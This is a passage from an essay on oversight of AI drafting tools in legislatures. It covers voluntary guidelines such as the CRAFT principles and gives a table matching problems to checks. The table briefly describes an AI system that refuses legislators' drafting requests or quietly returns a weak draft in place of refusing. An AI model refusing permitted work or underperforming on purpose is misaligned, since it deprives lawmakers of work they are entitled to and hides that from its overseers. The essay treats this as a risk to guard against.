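Several organisations have written voluntary guidelines to fill the gap. In July 2024 the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, published 40 guidelines written by 22 experts from seven countries. They cover ethics, human autonomy, privacy and security, oversight, system design and training. They also address biased data, so they could help with slanted text. But Bar-Siman-Tov's outline of them includes nothing specifically about policy options that an AI system never suggests.

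The IPU published its own guidelines the same year. Bar-Siman-Tov mentions them but does not describe their contents, so his article does not show whether they cover omitted options or mainly accuracy and privacy.

The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) come closest to addressing omissions. Rigour requires people to check the accuracy of a model's output against original sources. Under fairness, policymakers should identify the groups, ideas and perspectives that the model has missed or under-represented at each stage of their work, and look for them in other sources. An aide who followed this advice might ask a labour economist about low incomes and hear about the minimum wage, which the chatbot had not listed.

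The principle of control also helps keep other drafts available. Under this principle, institutions should choose their own models instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and should stay able to do the work without AI. A legislature would meet the second requirement by keeping its drafting lawyers instead of replacing them with a single system.

Fourie and colleagues wrote these principles for policymakers in general, not for legislatures. They report no trial of the principles and don't explain how an aide can recognise an idea she has never come across. A legislature could turn the fairness principle into a procedure by requiring, for every major bill, at least one source outside the AI system, such as another state's law or a lawyer's draft.

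### Matching the check to the problem

The table below matches each problem with the check that seems most likely to catch it. For rejected proposals, the checks are the record of refusals and the right to a human draft, both proposed earlier.

| Problem | Check that fits | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted options | A competing draft, or a survey of other states' laws | A source outside the AI system, and someone with a reason to look, such as the minority | Both sources leave out the same option |
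| Slanted wording | A competing draft, with the sponsor's instructions for comparison | Two drafts written from the same instructions, and time to read them | Both drafts have the same slant, or nobody studies the differences |
| Rejected proposals | A record of refusals and a right to a human draft | Stored requests, and lawyers who can write a bill without AI | The system returns a weak draft instead of refusing, or the session ends first |
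| Legal error | Legal review, with the help of the Comparative Print Suite | Enough lawyers, and a complete database of current law | Members skip a slow review, or staff ignore the error messages |
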